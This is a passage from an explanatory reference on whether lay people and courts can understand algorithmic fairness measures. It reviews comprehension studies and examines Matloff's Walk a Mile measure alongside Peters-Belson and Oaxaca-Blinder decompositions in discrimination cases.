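People who understood their rule better liked it slightly less, possibly because they noticed its drawbacks. For example, demographic parity could require the company to hire someone unqualified. Saha and colleagues worry that the people who understand algorithmic bias least will also be the least likely to protest about it. A more mundane explanation is that some participants may have ticked "agree" on every question without reading it, which would make them seem to like the rule while scoring badly. The researchers removed participants who wrote nonsense, but they could not have caught everyone who was careless.

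How well people understood a rule barely predicted whether they liked it (the correlation was −0.11). This gives no reason to expect that people will accept a fairness measure once they understand it. Chief Justice Roberts, for example, could recite the formula for the efficiency gap but thought the public would call it baloney.

### Feeling sure of an answer

Earlier studies of forensic evidence found that both lay people and judges tended to overestimate their own understanding. Something similar seems to be true of fairness measures. In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, people who felt more confident that they could apply the rule tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39). In the second, the typical participant again felt confident, but confidence had no relation to the score. Fifteen participants in that survey rated themselves as experts in machine learning, but self-rated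 expertise had no relation to the score either.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, examined this gap between subjective and objective understanding in more detail. They built FairAware, a dashboard that lets people without technical training check whether software treats groups fairly. Their participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. The software suggested vacancies to job seekers, and the data were artificial, so the researchers could plant biases in them. For example, they gave the women in the data fewer skills on average and more gaps in employment.

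The dashboard had four measures:

- **Group balance** compares how often a group receives suggestions with the average for everyone.
- **The impact ratio** divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
- **Consistency** is how often similar candidates receive the same result.
- **What-if fairness** is how often the result would change if a candidate's record gave a different sex, age or other sensitive characteristic.

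It also combined the four into an overall score, and users could change how much each measure counted.

Participants went through a tutorial, took a test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the same test again. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, less than half a point out of 12.5. Even this small gain may not be due to the dashboard, because no comparison group took the test twice without using it. The low scores aren't quite as bad as they look, because most of the marks involved the overall score, which is peculiar to this dashboard, and only 16% were for saying what the measures mean.

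Despite this, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". Of the remaining 14, four named the wrong group, and most of the others gave answers too vague to mark as correct. People who spent longer on the task did better, but neither test score predicted who would succeed.

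The dashboard put a green, orange or red background behind each result, so users could find the worst one without knowing what it measured. Mock jurors were also better at ranking pieces of forensic evidence side by side than at judging one piece on its own. A chart like this could help a fact-finder quickly see which group did worst. It would not help with the questions courts usually have to decide, such as whether the gap is large enough to matter or whether the employer has a good reason for it.

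Participants' prior familiarity with fairness measures had a correlation of 0.51 with how well they felt they understood the dashboard, but only 0.20 with how well they understood it when tested. With 70 participants, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. Familiarity may help a little, but it raises confidence more than knowledge. HR employees did no better than job seekers. A judge who has heard a few cases about hiring software could feel confident about impact ratios without being any better at interpreting them.

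### Getting the impact ratio backwards

The FairAware test included two questions about the impact ratio, the measure American courts are most likely to see. In a multiple-choice question about what a ratio of 0.75 means, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right answer before using the dashboard and 43 did afterwards. The next question required them to explain the ratio in their own words. They could have copied from the multiple-choice options, which were still on the screen, but 16 of the 40 who had just chosen the right answer got no marks for their explanation.

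Verheyden and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. That is probably right, but 11 of the 30 people who did not choose the right option also got full marks for their explanation. Explanations earned credit for mentioning that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged one. They did not have to say whether a high or a low number is a bad sign, which is what a fact-finder most needs to know.

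The researchers themselves got this wrong in their discussion, where they warn that some people might take a high impact ratio to mean that an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". By their own definition, the ratio is a group's rate divided by that of the most privileged group, and values below 0.8 are a sign of discrimination. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more equal the treatment. They marked the test using the correct reading, so the mistake doesn't affect the results. But a judge writing an opinion could make the same mistake, since even people who designed a dashboard and a test around this ratio did.

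Part of the trouble may be that different measures have different ideal values. A group balance of zero is perfect, while an impact ratio of zero is as bad as possible. The 80% rule in the pop-up explanation of the ratio confused two of the five people interviewed during the design, so the researchers removed the rule. Another suggestion was to add the word "only", as in "only 75%", so that readers would see at once that a low figure is bad. An expert witness could easily do the same, although the employer's lawyer might object that "only" is an argument rather than a measurement.

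### Explanations and judgments of fairness

An expert might explain how software reached its decision about one person instead of presenting a statistic about a group. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether the style of explanation affects how fair people think the decision is. They gave 160 online workers in the United States six cases each in which software had predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The data were real records from Broward County, Florida. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation.

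| Style | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each characteristic, such as age or prior convictions, counts towards the prediction |
| Demographic | What share of past defendants with each characteristic had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's record would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | How many past defendants with an identical record had the predicted outcome |

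Half the participants judged predictions from a model that was trained on the original data and gave weight to race. The other half judged predictions from a model trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce this bias. Participants rated the second model as fairer, so on average they noticed the difference.

Participants also gave lower ratings when changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. This difference was larger for people who saw sensitivity or case-based explanations, which are about the individual, than for those who saw influence or demographic explanations, which are about the model in general. The evidence that explanation style mattered in this way was strongest for the comparison between sensitivity and influence explanations.

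Some participants saw the sensitivity explanation, which stated that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. It lowered ratings only among participants who already thought it was unfair to use race. About a third thought it was fair or had no view. Those who thought it was fair apparently understood the explanation as well as anyone else, since it is hard to misread, but saw no problem with using race. Jurors will differ in the same way, and a clearer chart won't settle the disagreement, though a judge's instruction about the law might.

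People also tended to rate decisions as less fair when the explanation was case-based, though this result could be due to chance. Their comments suggest why. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. The objection is sensible, but the other styles of explanation hid the same weakness, so case-based explanations may make software look less fair only because they reveal more about it.

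A party in a lawsuit would choose whichever style suited its case. Influence explanations made people who already trusted machine learning rate the software as even fairer, so an employer might prefer them. A rejected applicant would want the sensitivity style, but it can hurt the applicant's case. Even with the model that gave weight to race, changing race alone reversed only 23 of about 1,000 predictions, all of them borderline. For almost everyone else, a sensitivity explanation would not have listed race as something that could change the outcome by itself, so the model would have seemed not to discriminate.

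Dodge and colleagues use "disparate impact" for a case in which changing a person's race changes the prediction. In American employment law, that would be closer to disparate treatment, so the term could cause trouble if an expert cited the study.

### The measures people choose

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) let 18 people with no background in AI choose among eight fairness measures for software that rates credit applicants. Each participant spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained the measures in words, charts and individual cases, and then ranked their three favourites.

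Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although it is among the measures that AI researchers use most. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, more than chose any other measure. It requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job or similar savings. An expert makes the same kind of comparison when adjusting for a covariate, such as by comparing men and women within each college in the admissions example.

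One participant said that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing people with the same credit history would not remove the unfairness between age groups. Experts in discrimination cases have the same argument about covariates that may reflect past discrimination. Someone with no training could see the problem after an hour, which is encouraging, but only one of the 18 participants raised it.

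Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more freedom by letting them decide which characteristics the software should treat fairly and choose a measure for each one. They recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of the 26 who judged fairness by the software's results. The analysis covered 128 pairs of characteristics and measures. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. The most popular choice, in 31 pairs, was counterfactual fairness, the same idea as FairAware's what-if measure. Participants designed their own measure in 28 pairs, mostly by combining existing ones.

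Counterfactual fairness is understandably popular, since something is wrong if changing "female" to "male" on an application changes the result. But software can pass this test and still put women at a disadvantage. Suppose it isn't given an applicant's sex but gives lower scores for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. Changing the sex on an application would have no effect, because the gap would still be there. Disparate-impact law exists largely to deal with neutral-looking practices of this kind. A fact-finder who thinks of discrimination only in terms of this test could wrongly conclude that software can't discriminate if it doesn't use sex.

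The same intuition appears in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026). The study's 18 participants first described fairness in their own words, then turned their ideas into 47 precise criteria with help from the researchers and a software tool. Eighteen of the criteria addressed how the AI being assessed may use people's characteristics, rather than its results. More than half of those 18 banned the use of certain characteristics, such as gender or being a foreign worker.

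However, some participants in that study came up with more sophisticated measures. Five built new measures of results, and three of those five arrived at the false negative rate, which the researchers had not shown them, although they had seen the closely related measure of equal opportunity. In the survey by Saha and colleagues, by contrast, the false negative version was the hardest to understand. It may be easier to start from the worry that a bank will turn away people who would have repaid than to understand a sentence about the fraction of qualified candidates who do not receive offers. An expert could begin with one such applicant and then introduce the rate.

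These preferences don't prove that people understood what they were choosing. In *EARN Fairness*, eight of the 18 participants found the tool mentally demanding. In *I think this is fair*, nine participants said it took a lot of time and effort to understand the measures, even though 29 of the 30 people recruited had a university degree. One participant combined consistency with counterfactual fairness and thought that if the software satisfied one, it would satisfy the other. This is wrong because software that ignores gender can still give different results to two very similar people if they fall on opposite sides of its cutoff.

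### How large a gap people will tolerate

In all three credit studies, participants set a threshold for how much unfairness they would accept. In *EARN Fairness*, the average threshold for gaps between groups was about 9 percentage points, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 30. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, most thresholds were between 0 and 20%. In *I think this is fair*, the average thresholds for the most common pairs were about 3% to 6%, and the researchers conclude that people are stricter than the four-fifths rule, which allows a 20% deviation.

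This comparison doesn't work, because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, while the thresholds for group measures were differences in percentage points. The average participant in *EARN Fairness* would have accepted the 4-point gap at the university that admits 5% of men and 1% of women, although the women's admission rate is only 20% of the men's, far below four-fifths. Employers often reject most applicants, so a tolerance of a few percentage points could be much laxer than the federal guideline.

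The thresholds suggest that people will not agree on how large a gap matters. Only two of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* gave identical sets of answers. Jurors who had to decide this question without guidance from the court would probably disagree about as much.

### Reaching agreement in a group

After the individual sessions, Luo and colleagues split the *EARN Fairness* participants into three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences, and asked each team to agree on a fairness measure. One person did not turn up.

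One team mostly used majority votes to narrow down the options. In another, members began by presenting their favourite measures and their reasons, but this changed nobody's mind. In the third, two members on opposite sides dominated the debate. All three teams eventually settled on combining conditional statistical parity with one or both of the measures of fairness to individuals, but they disagreed about which should come first.

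Discussion did seem to improve some people's understanding. When working alone, one member of the team that voted had not fully seen the problem with the consistency measure, which compares each applicant with similar "neighbours". In the discussion, this participant argued against the measure because "you have to explain again what this neighbor means". The remark also suggests that an easily explained measure has an advantage in the jury room, where jurors have to explain it to one another without the expert.

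A jury has much less freedom than these teams did, because the law and the judge's instructions determine what the plaintiff must prove. Jurors can't settle an argument by adopting both sides' measures. The teams' task also had no correct answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they understood the measures.

### From a survey to a trial

None of the participants in these studies were judges or jurors deliberating on a verdict. The samples of Saha and colleagues come closest to a jury pool, since they included people of all ages and levels of education. But those people answered alone, and the second survey took them about 16 minutes on average. Jurors may hear an expert for hours, and in some courts they can ask questions. They also know that their decision affects real people. A score of 0.53 may therefore underestimate what a jury could achieve.

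A trial would be harder in other ways. None of the participants heard opposing experts, and Saha and colleagues gave each person a single rule to apply. Two experts in a discrimination suit may well propose different rules for the same decisions. In the hiring example at the start of this reference, the software had equal error rates but unequal selection rates, so both sides could cite accurate numbers. None of these studies tested whether people can follow such a dispute. The credit studies did let people compare several measures, but the researchers mainly recorded which ones they preferred and why.

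The survey also made error rates simpler than they are in court, because the outside firm knew exactly which applicants were qualified, including the rejected ones. A real employer doesn't know this, and the plaintiff may dispute the employer's definition of "qualified". People struggled with the false negative rate even without these complications. Calculating selection rates doesn't require deciding who was qualified, which gives demographic parity and the impact ratio a practical advantage with lay audiences, whatever people think of them as definitions of fairness.

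Confidence is a poor guide to understanding. This finding is the most likely to carry over, since it has appeared with both fairness measures and forensic evidence, and among both judges and lay people. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short quizzes for users of fairness tools, such as asking whether the overall score would go up or down if one measure got worse. A judge can't easily quiz jurors during a trial, but lawyers or court staff could test an explanation on mock jurors beforehand by asking what a measure implies for a new set of applicants, rather than whether the explanation was clear. A judge sitting alone could describe a measure to the experts in open court and let them correct any mistake before the ruling. These methods would also suit measures that none of these studies included, such as Walk a Mile, which Norman Matloff designed with courts in mind.

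## A fairness measure designed for judges and juries

Walk a Mile (WaM) measures the average outcome one group would have if it kept its own characteristics but were treated as another group is. Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, proposed it in *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) after serving as an expert witness in several discrimination suits, including one against Google. Matloff wanted a measure that judges and jurors would find intuitive and that could survive a challenge under *Daubert*.

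An expert can state a WaM result in one sentence. For example, the men in one set of census data earned $63,554 on average, but would have earned $53,830 if they had been paid like women with the same characteristics.

### Seven criteria

Matloff lists seven things a fairness measure should do.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Make sense to non-specialists | Journalists, the public and the people in a lawsuit have to follow it, as well as software developers. |
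| Be simple enough to describe in plain language | Most jurors have probably never studied statistics, and even judges have needed an official guide to it. |
| Mention few conditional quantities | People often confuse them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, newspapers had to explain what a false positive rate was. |
| Give one number for each pair of groups | Some methods instead describe many imaginary people, such as a single woman of 36 with $1,200 in the bank. This is too much detail for a trial. |
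| Come with a standard error | Courts expect experts to allow for chance, and very few fairness measures do. |
| Work for combined groups, such as Black women | Racism and sexism together can do more harm than the sum of the two. |
| Account for covariates | Occupation, for example, is related to both pay and sex, so software can in effect use a person's sex without being given it. |

Matloff does not claim that WaM is the only measure that meets these criteria. Most existing measures meet several of them, but the one they usually fail is having a standard error.

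Some of the criteria conflict. Reporting one number per pair of groups is less simple than it sounds, because each pair has two directions (men treated as women, and women treated as men). Four racial groups therefore produce 12 numbers, and dividing each group by sex produces 56.

WaM also depends on conditional quantities, since it uses women's average pay given their occupation and age. Matloff answers that the plain wording keeps these quantities in the background. This makes the result easier to follow, but an expert still has to name the covariates, or jurors won't know what to question.

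Even Matloff seems to have mixed up two conditional probabilities. One part of the paper extends WaM to the false positive rate, but the formula there gives the share of positive predictions that are wrong. In hiring, the false positive rate would be the share of unqualified people who are selected, while the formula gives the share of selected people who are unqualified.

### How the calculation works

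Suppose a firm employs only engineers and technicians.

| | Share of men | Share of women | Men's average pay | Women's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 40% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Technicians | 20% | 60% | $60,000 | $58,000 |

The men earn $92,000 on average and the women $70,800. To find what the men would earn if they were treated as the women are, an expert takes three steps:

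1. Fit a model of pay using only the women. Here the model is just women's average pay in each job.
2. Apply it to each man, which gives every male engineer $90,000 and every male technician $58,000.
3. Average the results. 80% of $90,000 plus 20% of $58,000 is $83,600.

The men would therefore lose $8,400. The same steps in the other direction give the women $76,000, a gain of $5,200.

In general, if fⱼ is the model fitted to group j, and group i has nᵢ members with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on:

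WaM(i, j) = [fⱼ(x₁) + fⱼ(x₂) + … ] / nᵢ

When i and j are the same group, WaM is simply that group's actual average. (Matloff's printed formula for the estimate leaves out the division by nᵢ, but the results in the paper are clearly averages.)

Real data usually contain too many combinations of characteristics for a table like the one above, so the expert needs a statistical model. Matloff allows almost any kind, including linear regression and random forests, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

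The census data describe programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley in 2000. They record age, education, weeks worked and which of six occupations each person had. Women were more often in the worst-paid occupation (31% of women and 20% of men), which averaged about $50,400. Men were more often in the best-paid one (17% of men and 6% of women), which averaged about $69,500. Using linear regression, Matloff obtained these averages:

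| | Treated as men are | Treated as women are |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $63,554 | $53,830 |
| Women | $58,647 | $50,403 |

The actual gap between men and women is $13,151. WaM splits it into a part due to treatment and a part due to characteristics, and there are two ways to do this.

| | Due to treatment | Due to characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the men | $63,554 − $53,830 = $9,724 | $53,830 − $50,403 = $3,427 |
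| Starting from the women | $58,647 − $50,403 = $8,244 | $63,554 − $58,647 = $4,907 |

Treatment therefore accounts for 74% of the gap by one calculation and 63% by the other. "Treatment" here means anything that makes pay differ between men and women whose recorded characteristics are the same, which may or may not be discrimination. The results also depend on the choice of model, and with random forests the women's gain rises from $8,244 to $9,061.

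### The COMPAS scores

Matloff also applied WaM to COMPAS, commercial software that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. White defendants had an average score of 3.67, which would rise to 4.19 if the software treated them as it treated Black defendants with the same age, sex and criminal history. Black defendants averaged 5.28, which would fall to 4.78 if it treated them as it treated comparable white defendants. Here both changes are about 0.5 points, so about 0.5 of the 1.61-point gap is due to treatment. The rest is due to differences in the characteristics Matloff included.

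People were already arguing about COMPAS using other measures. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), ProPublica found that the software had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white ones as low-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct, for the same reason that the hiring software described earlier could have equal error rates but unequal shares of qualified people among those it selected.

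WaM doesn't use data on who reoffended, so it doesn't settle this dispute. It shows that defendants with similar records got different scores, but not whose scores were more accurate.

### Two ways to calculate the standard error

For linear regression, Matloff derives a formula. Let x̄ᵢ be the list of average characteristics in group i, and bⱼ the list of coefficients fitted to group j, such as the extra pay for each year of age. Then:

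variance of WaM(i, j) = x̄ᵢᵀ Cov(bⱼ) x̄ᵢ + bⱼᵀ Cov(Xᵢ) bⱼ / nᵢ

The standard error is the square root of this expression. Cov measures how much quantities vary, separately and together, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The part before the plus sign is the uncertainty in the model, which is large if group j is small. The part after it is the uncertainty that comes from which members of group i happen to be in the data.

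An expert who wants to use this formula should change two things. Matloff shifts all the data to have an average of zero and drops the constant from the regression, but each group's own regression generally still has a constant, so it is safer to keep it. The formula also gives the standard error of the hypothetical average alone, while a court would want the standard error of the gap between that average and the actual one.

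For other models, Matloff uses the bootstrap. A computer draws a new data set at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and redoes the whole calculation. After many draws, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. This is slower than a formula, but it works for almost any model and gives the standard error of the gap directly.

With 100 draws from the COMPAS data, women's average score was 4.11 and would have been 3.65 if the software had treated them as men. The gap is 0.46 with a standard error of 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.56. Matloff concludes that "the bias is real". The interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but like any confidence interval, it doesn't account for a missing covariate or a model that fits badly.

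### Older versions of the same idea

Demographers and economists have been making the same calculation as WaM for decades, though Matloff presents the measure as new. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into two parts. One part came from their different mixes of age, sex and race, and the other from different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately did something similar for wages using linear regression. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that neither knew of Kitagawa's work.

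Economists now often call this the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska object to the combined name because the original methods are identical only when the outcome is yes or no, every covariate is categorical, and the regression is linear.

In WaM's notation, the decomposition for groups i and j is:

actual gap = [WaM(i, i) − WaM(i, j)] + [WaM(i, j) − WaM(j, j)]

Economists call the first bracket ($9,724 in the census example) the unexplained part and the second ($3,427) the explained part, meaning explained by the covariates. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothetical average exactly as Matloff does and also allows models other than linear regression.

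Peters-Belson regression is closer still to what an expert would do in a pay case. It fits a model to the men's salaries, uses it to predict each woman's salary, and averages the differences between the women's actual and predicted salaries. This is WaM for women treated as men. Peters introduced the idea in 1941 and Belson in 1956, to compare people who had received a treatment with people who had not.

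Matloff cites none of this work, but the history would help an expert get WaM admitted. An expert who presents WaM as an invention from 2022 invites questions under *Daubert* about testing and general acceptance. Calling it Peters-Belson regression lets the expert point to a long record of use.

### Peters-Belson regression in court

Courts have accepted Peters-Belson regression as evidence, as well as the more common method of putting men and women in one regression with an indicator for sex. *Kernel Function in Local Linear Peters-Belson Regression* (Bolbolian Ghalibaf, 2018) reproduces the data from *EEOC v. Shelby County Government*, a suit that began with a 1983 complaint by a clerical worker at a Tennessee criminal court. The data cover only 16 men and 15 women, and the only covariate is seniority, so the calculation is easy to check by hand.

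The men's regression line starts at $914 per pay period and rises by $5.95 for each month of seniority. The women's starts at $885 and rises by $4.33. Applying the men's line to four of the women gives:

| Seniority in months | Actual pay | Pay on the men's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | $1,474 | $1,676 | −$202 |
| 64 | $1,000 | $1,295 | −$295 |
| 17 | $1,000 | $1,015 | −$15 |
| 13 | $1,000 | $991 | +$9 |

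Across all 15 women, the average shortfall is $141 per pay period, with a standard error of about $33. Only one earned more than the men's line predicts.

The individual figures have an advantage over a single regression with an indicator for sex, which usually assumes that the gap is the same for everyone. Here the gap between the lines grows from about $45 after 10 months to $224 after 120 months. A juror can also use one woman's row to see how the expert calculated her figure.

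*Denny v. Westfield State College* (1987) shows how one judge handled the method. Three women who had taught at the college sued under Title VII, and a federal judge in Massachusetts heard the case without a jury. For each year from 1974 to 1984, the plaintiffs' expert, the statistician Arlene Ash, fitted a formula to predict the men's salaries from departmental group, rank, seniority, earlier experience and years since the final degree. She then applied it to the women. Every year, the women were paid less on average than the formula predicted, by between $485 and $1,996. For Catherine Dower, who taught music, the estimated shortfall over the 11 years was $40,143.

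The college's expert, the labour economist Ernest Kendall, raised several objections:

- **The relationship might not be a straight line.** Ash had tried a curve, which fitted better and made the women's shortfall larger. She left it out to keep the model simple.
- **The departments were in the wrong groups.** Ash had combined 19 departments into five groups. Kendall thought it made no sense that her model had scientists earning less than social scientists.
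- **The model omitted awards for distinguished service.** Ash thought the awards might themselves be discriminatory. She had also run some regressions that included them, and the results were not significantly different.

The judge accepted Ash's analysis, ruled for the women and based their back pay on her yearly averages. The opinion explains the method in one clear sentence. The judge also noticed a problem that neither side had raised. Ash's social science group combined psychology, where predicted pay was highest, with sociology, where it was among the lowest.

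But a footnote in the opinion describes a p-value as "the likelihood that something is the result of pure randomness", which is the usual fallacy. It then quotes Ash's correct explanation. So this judge understood the comparison between women and similar men very well but misunderstood the p-value. That is mildly encouraging for WaM, although this is only one judge, who had months to write the opinion.

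### Two directions, two answers

The treatment part of the gap depends on the direction because the two calculations average over different people. In the firm with engineers and technicians, women lose $10,000 a year if they are engineers but only $2,000 if they are technicians. Most of the men are engineers, so starting from the men gives more weight to the larger loss.

Statisticians have proposed many compromises. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several, including averaging the two groups' coefficients, weighting them by group size, and fitting one regression to everyone. None of these has become standard, and each would add to what a jury needs explained.

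In a suit over lost pay, a good reason to start from the women is that the court wants to know how much more they would have earned if the employer had paid them as it paid men. In the census example, that is $8,244. Matloff starts from the men instead and gets $9,724, which may be the better figure for making men imagine discrimination but doesn't measure what the women lost.

The two directions can give opposite answers about which group is at a disadvantage. Quintero and colleagues compared death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 overlapping selections of patients. With linear regression, the explained or the unexplained part changed sign between directions in 27 of the 139, but both answers were statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of those. With TabPFN, a large pre-trained machine learning model, the sign changed in 76, and both answers were significant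 in 19 of those.

Among patients selected for moderately raised heart rates, men were 3.5 percentage points more likely to die than women. The men's condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap under the model fitted to women, but −0.7 points under the model fitted to men. The negative figure means that, according to that model, the men arrived in slightly better condition than the women. It could easily be due to chance, but a doctor who saw only that figure would draw a different conclusion from one who saw only the 2.1.

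Bolbolian Ghalibaf advises plotting the two groups' lines and looking for an omitted variable if they cross, because positive and negative differences would then cancel out in the average. He says this doesn't happen in practice, but that is too optimistic. In at least 16 of the 27 linear reversals that Quintero and colleagues found, the unexplained part changed sign, which can only happen if the two models cross.

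Quintero and colleagues rarely found reversals of that part in US labour force data, so pay cases may be safer than hospital ones. They still recommend always reporting both directions. Matloff's tables include both, and an expert who uses WaM should show the court the whole table.

### What "if you were women" assumes

Matloff writes that, apart from requiring the averages to exist, "there are really no statistical assumptions underlying WaM". This is defensible if WaM only describes data. But almost any juror will hear the sentence "if you were women, your mean would be only $53,830" as a claim about cause and effect, which needs at least two assumptions.

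One is that both groups contain comparable people. If the firm with engineers and technicians had no female engineers, nobody could know what it would pay one. A regression with other covariates would still produce a number by extending a pattern found among the female technicians. Matloff partly recognises the problem and warns that random forests and similar methods make biased predictions for people at the edge of the data. A thesis on pay cases, *Local Linear Peters-Belson Regression and its Applications to Employment Discrimination Cases*, reduces the problem by giving more weight to the men most like each woman. This also makes the method more like matching people in pairs, which jurors might find natural.

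The other assumption is that no important covariate is missing. The census data don't include employer or years of experience. If the men had more experience than women of the same age, some of the $9,724 is due to experience rather than treatment. An expert can also go wrong by including a covariate that reflects discrimination, which *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* calls included-variable bias.

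Even with good data, it isn't obvious what changing a person's sex or race would mean. For this reason, *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) considers changing the groups' characteristics instead. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defends adjusted wage gaps, but within a model where discrimination affects both people's qualifications and the pay they receive for them. In that model, the adjusted gap measures discrimination in setting pay but leaves out any discrimination that kept women from getting the qualifications.

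A more careful version of Matloff's sentence would be "women of the same age, education and occupation earned about $9,700 less than these men". It has less emotional force, but the expert could defend it under cross-examination.

### A test with a known answer

In most discrimination data, nobody knows what would have happened if people had belonged to another group, so nobody can check WaM's answer. An experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004 is an exception. They sent employers invented résumés, some with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, and others with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Employers called back about 10% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6% of those with Black-sounding names.

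Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the course notes *Logistic regression* explain, no group had better qualifications except by chance, and any real difference in callbacks was due to the names. So if the names were swapped, about 6% of the résumés that had white names should get callbacks, and about 10% of those that had Black names.

Matloff applied WaM to these data with random forests and got very different results.

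| | Actual callback rate | Expected under the other group's names | WaM, single run | WaM, average of 100 bootstrap draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-named résumés | 10% | About 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Black-named résumés | 6% | About 10% | 5% | 6% |

According to WaM, white applicants would lose six or seven percentage points by having Black names, while Black applicants would gain nothing by having white ones. Matloff finds it interesting that Black applicants did not seem to benefit, and concludes that Black names would cut white applicants' chances to about 40% of their original level. In the experiment, the figure was about 60%, and white names did help.

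The problem is probably the random forest rather than the definition of WaM. Matloff used default settings, and a random forest whose trees vote can underestimate how often a rare event happens, and callbacks were rare. The actual rates in the table are simple averages that don't come from the model, so any error in the model looks like a difference in treatment. A linear regression with a constant would have given roughly the right answer, because it reproduces the average of the group it is fitted to, and random assignment made the groups nearly alike.

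The standard errors did not reveal the bias. The bootstrap put the standard error of the 4% estimate at less than half a percentage point, although the true answer was about 6%. It repeated the same biased calculation 100 times, so the standard error mostly measured how much the results varied between repetitions.

In a trial, this error could help either side. Using the same experiment and method, the applicants' lawyer could claim that a Black name lowered an applicant's chances by six percentage points, and the employer's lawyer could claim that it had no effect. The correct figure is about four points. An expert could catch the problem by fitting the model to half of the Black-named résumés and applying it to the other half. If the model predicted a rate well below 6%, the expert would know not to trust it.

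Matloff's results for combined groups in this experiment appear to contain another mistake. The table lists actual callback rates of 7% for Black women and 10% for Black men, which cannot average to the overall Black rate of 6%. It lists 6% for white women and 9% for white men, which cannot average to the overall white rate of 10%. Swapping the labels for Black men and white women would fix both problems. If the labels were swapped by mistake, Matloff's comments on how Black men and Black women would fare in each other's place are about the wrong groups.

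### Later work

Matloff returned to the subject with a group of students. In *dsld*, Mittal, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) describe free software for analysing discrimination, intended partly for use in litigation, and an accompanying 80-page book for students and legal professionals. The functions they list do not include WaM.

The software includes matching, which compares each person with similar people in the other group. On what appears to be the same kind of Silicon Valley data, it estimates that men earn $9,634.50 more than similar women, with a standard error of about $380. This is close to the $9,724 that WaM gave for men, which suggests that WaM's result for the census data doesn't depend much on the linear model. But matching relies on the same covariates, so it would also miss any factors they leave out.

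Mittal and colleagues also stress that the gap between men and women often varies with age or occupation. For five people in the data, their regressions gave gaps ranging from about $5,700 to $24,900. This variation is hard to reconcile with Matloff's earlier wish for one number per pair of groups. An expert could give the average gap first and then show a few individual comparisons, which Peters-Belson regression allows.

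Others have looked for simple tests that don't require a prediction for each person. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, compare groups on both how often they receive a decision and how those decisions turn out. In hiring, the test would suggest discrimination if a firm hired women less often than men and the women it hired did better at the job, which would mean the firm had held women to a higher bar. They applied the test to police stops in California and found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. An older test that used only outcomes had suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large police agencies.

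### Whether jurors would understand it

Nobody seems to have tested WaM on lay people. Matloff says that non-specialists can easily grasp it but reports no experiment. Bolbolian Ghalibaf repeats the claim that judges and juries find Peters-Belson regression comparatively easy to understand, but also cites no test. Both claims come from people who already understood the methods, and the low scores in comprehension studies of other fairness measures are a reason not to accept either claim without testing it.

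Matloff hopes WaM will work partly through empathy. The name comes from the saying that you should walk a mile in someone's shoes before judging them, and the example about pay begins "Hey, you men out there!" Matloff thinks men may feel detached when they hear evidence of discrimination against women, and may relate to it better when the comparison is about their own pay.

A man who hears that women earn $13,151 less may assume that they chose lower-paid work. A WaM statement already addresses that objection, because it keeps the men's own occupations and changes only how they are treated. WaM also resembles counterfactual fairness, the most popular measure in one of the credit studies.

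However, the wording may have the least effect on the jurors it is meant to persuade. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, a similar "what if" explanation swayed only people who already objected to the use of race. Some men may also resent being singled out.

The law is another obstacle. American courts generally don't let lawyers ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place, because jurors are supposed to judge the evidence impartially. An expert who told the men on a jury to imagine being paid as women would probably draw an objection, but could avoid it by talking about the men in the data instead. Empathy also matters less if a judge decides the case alone.

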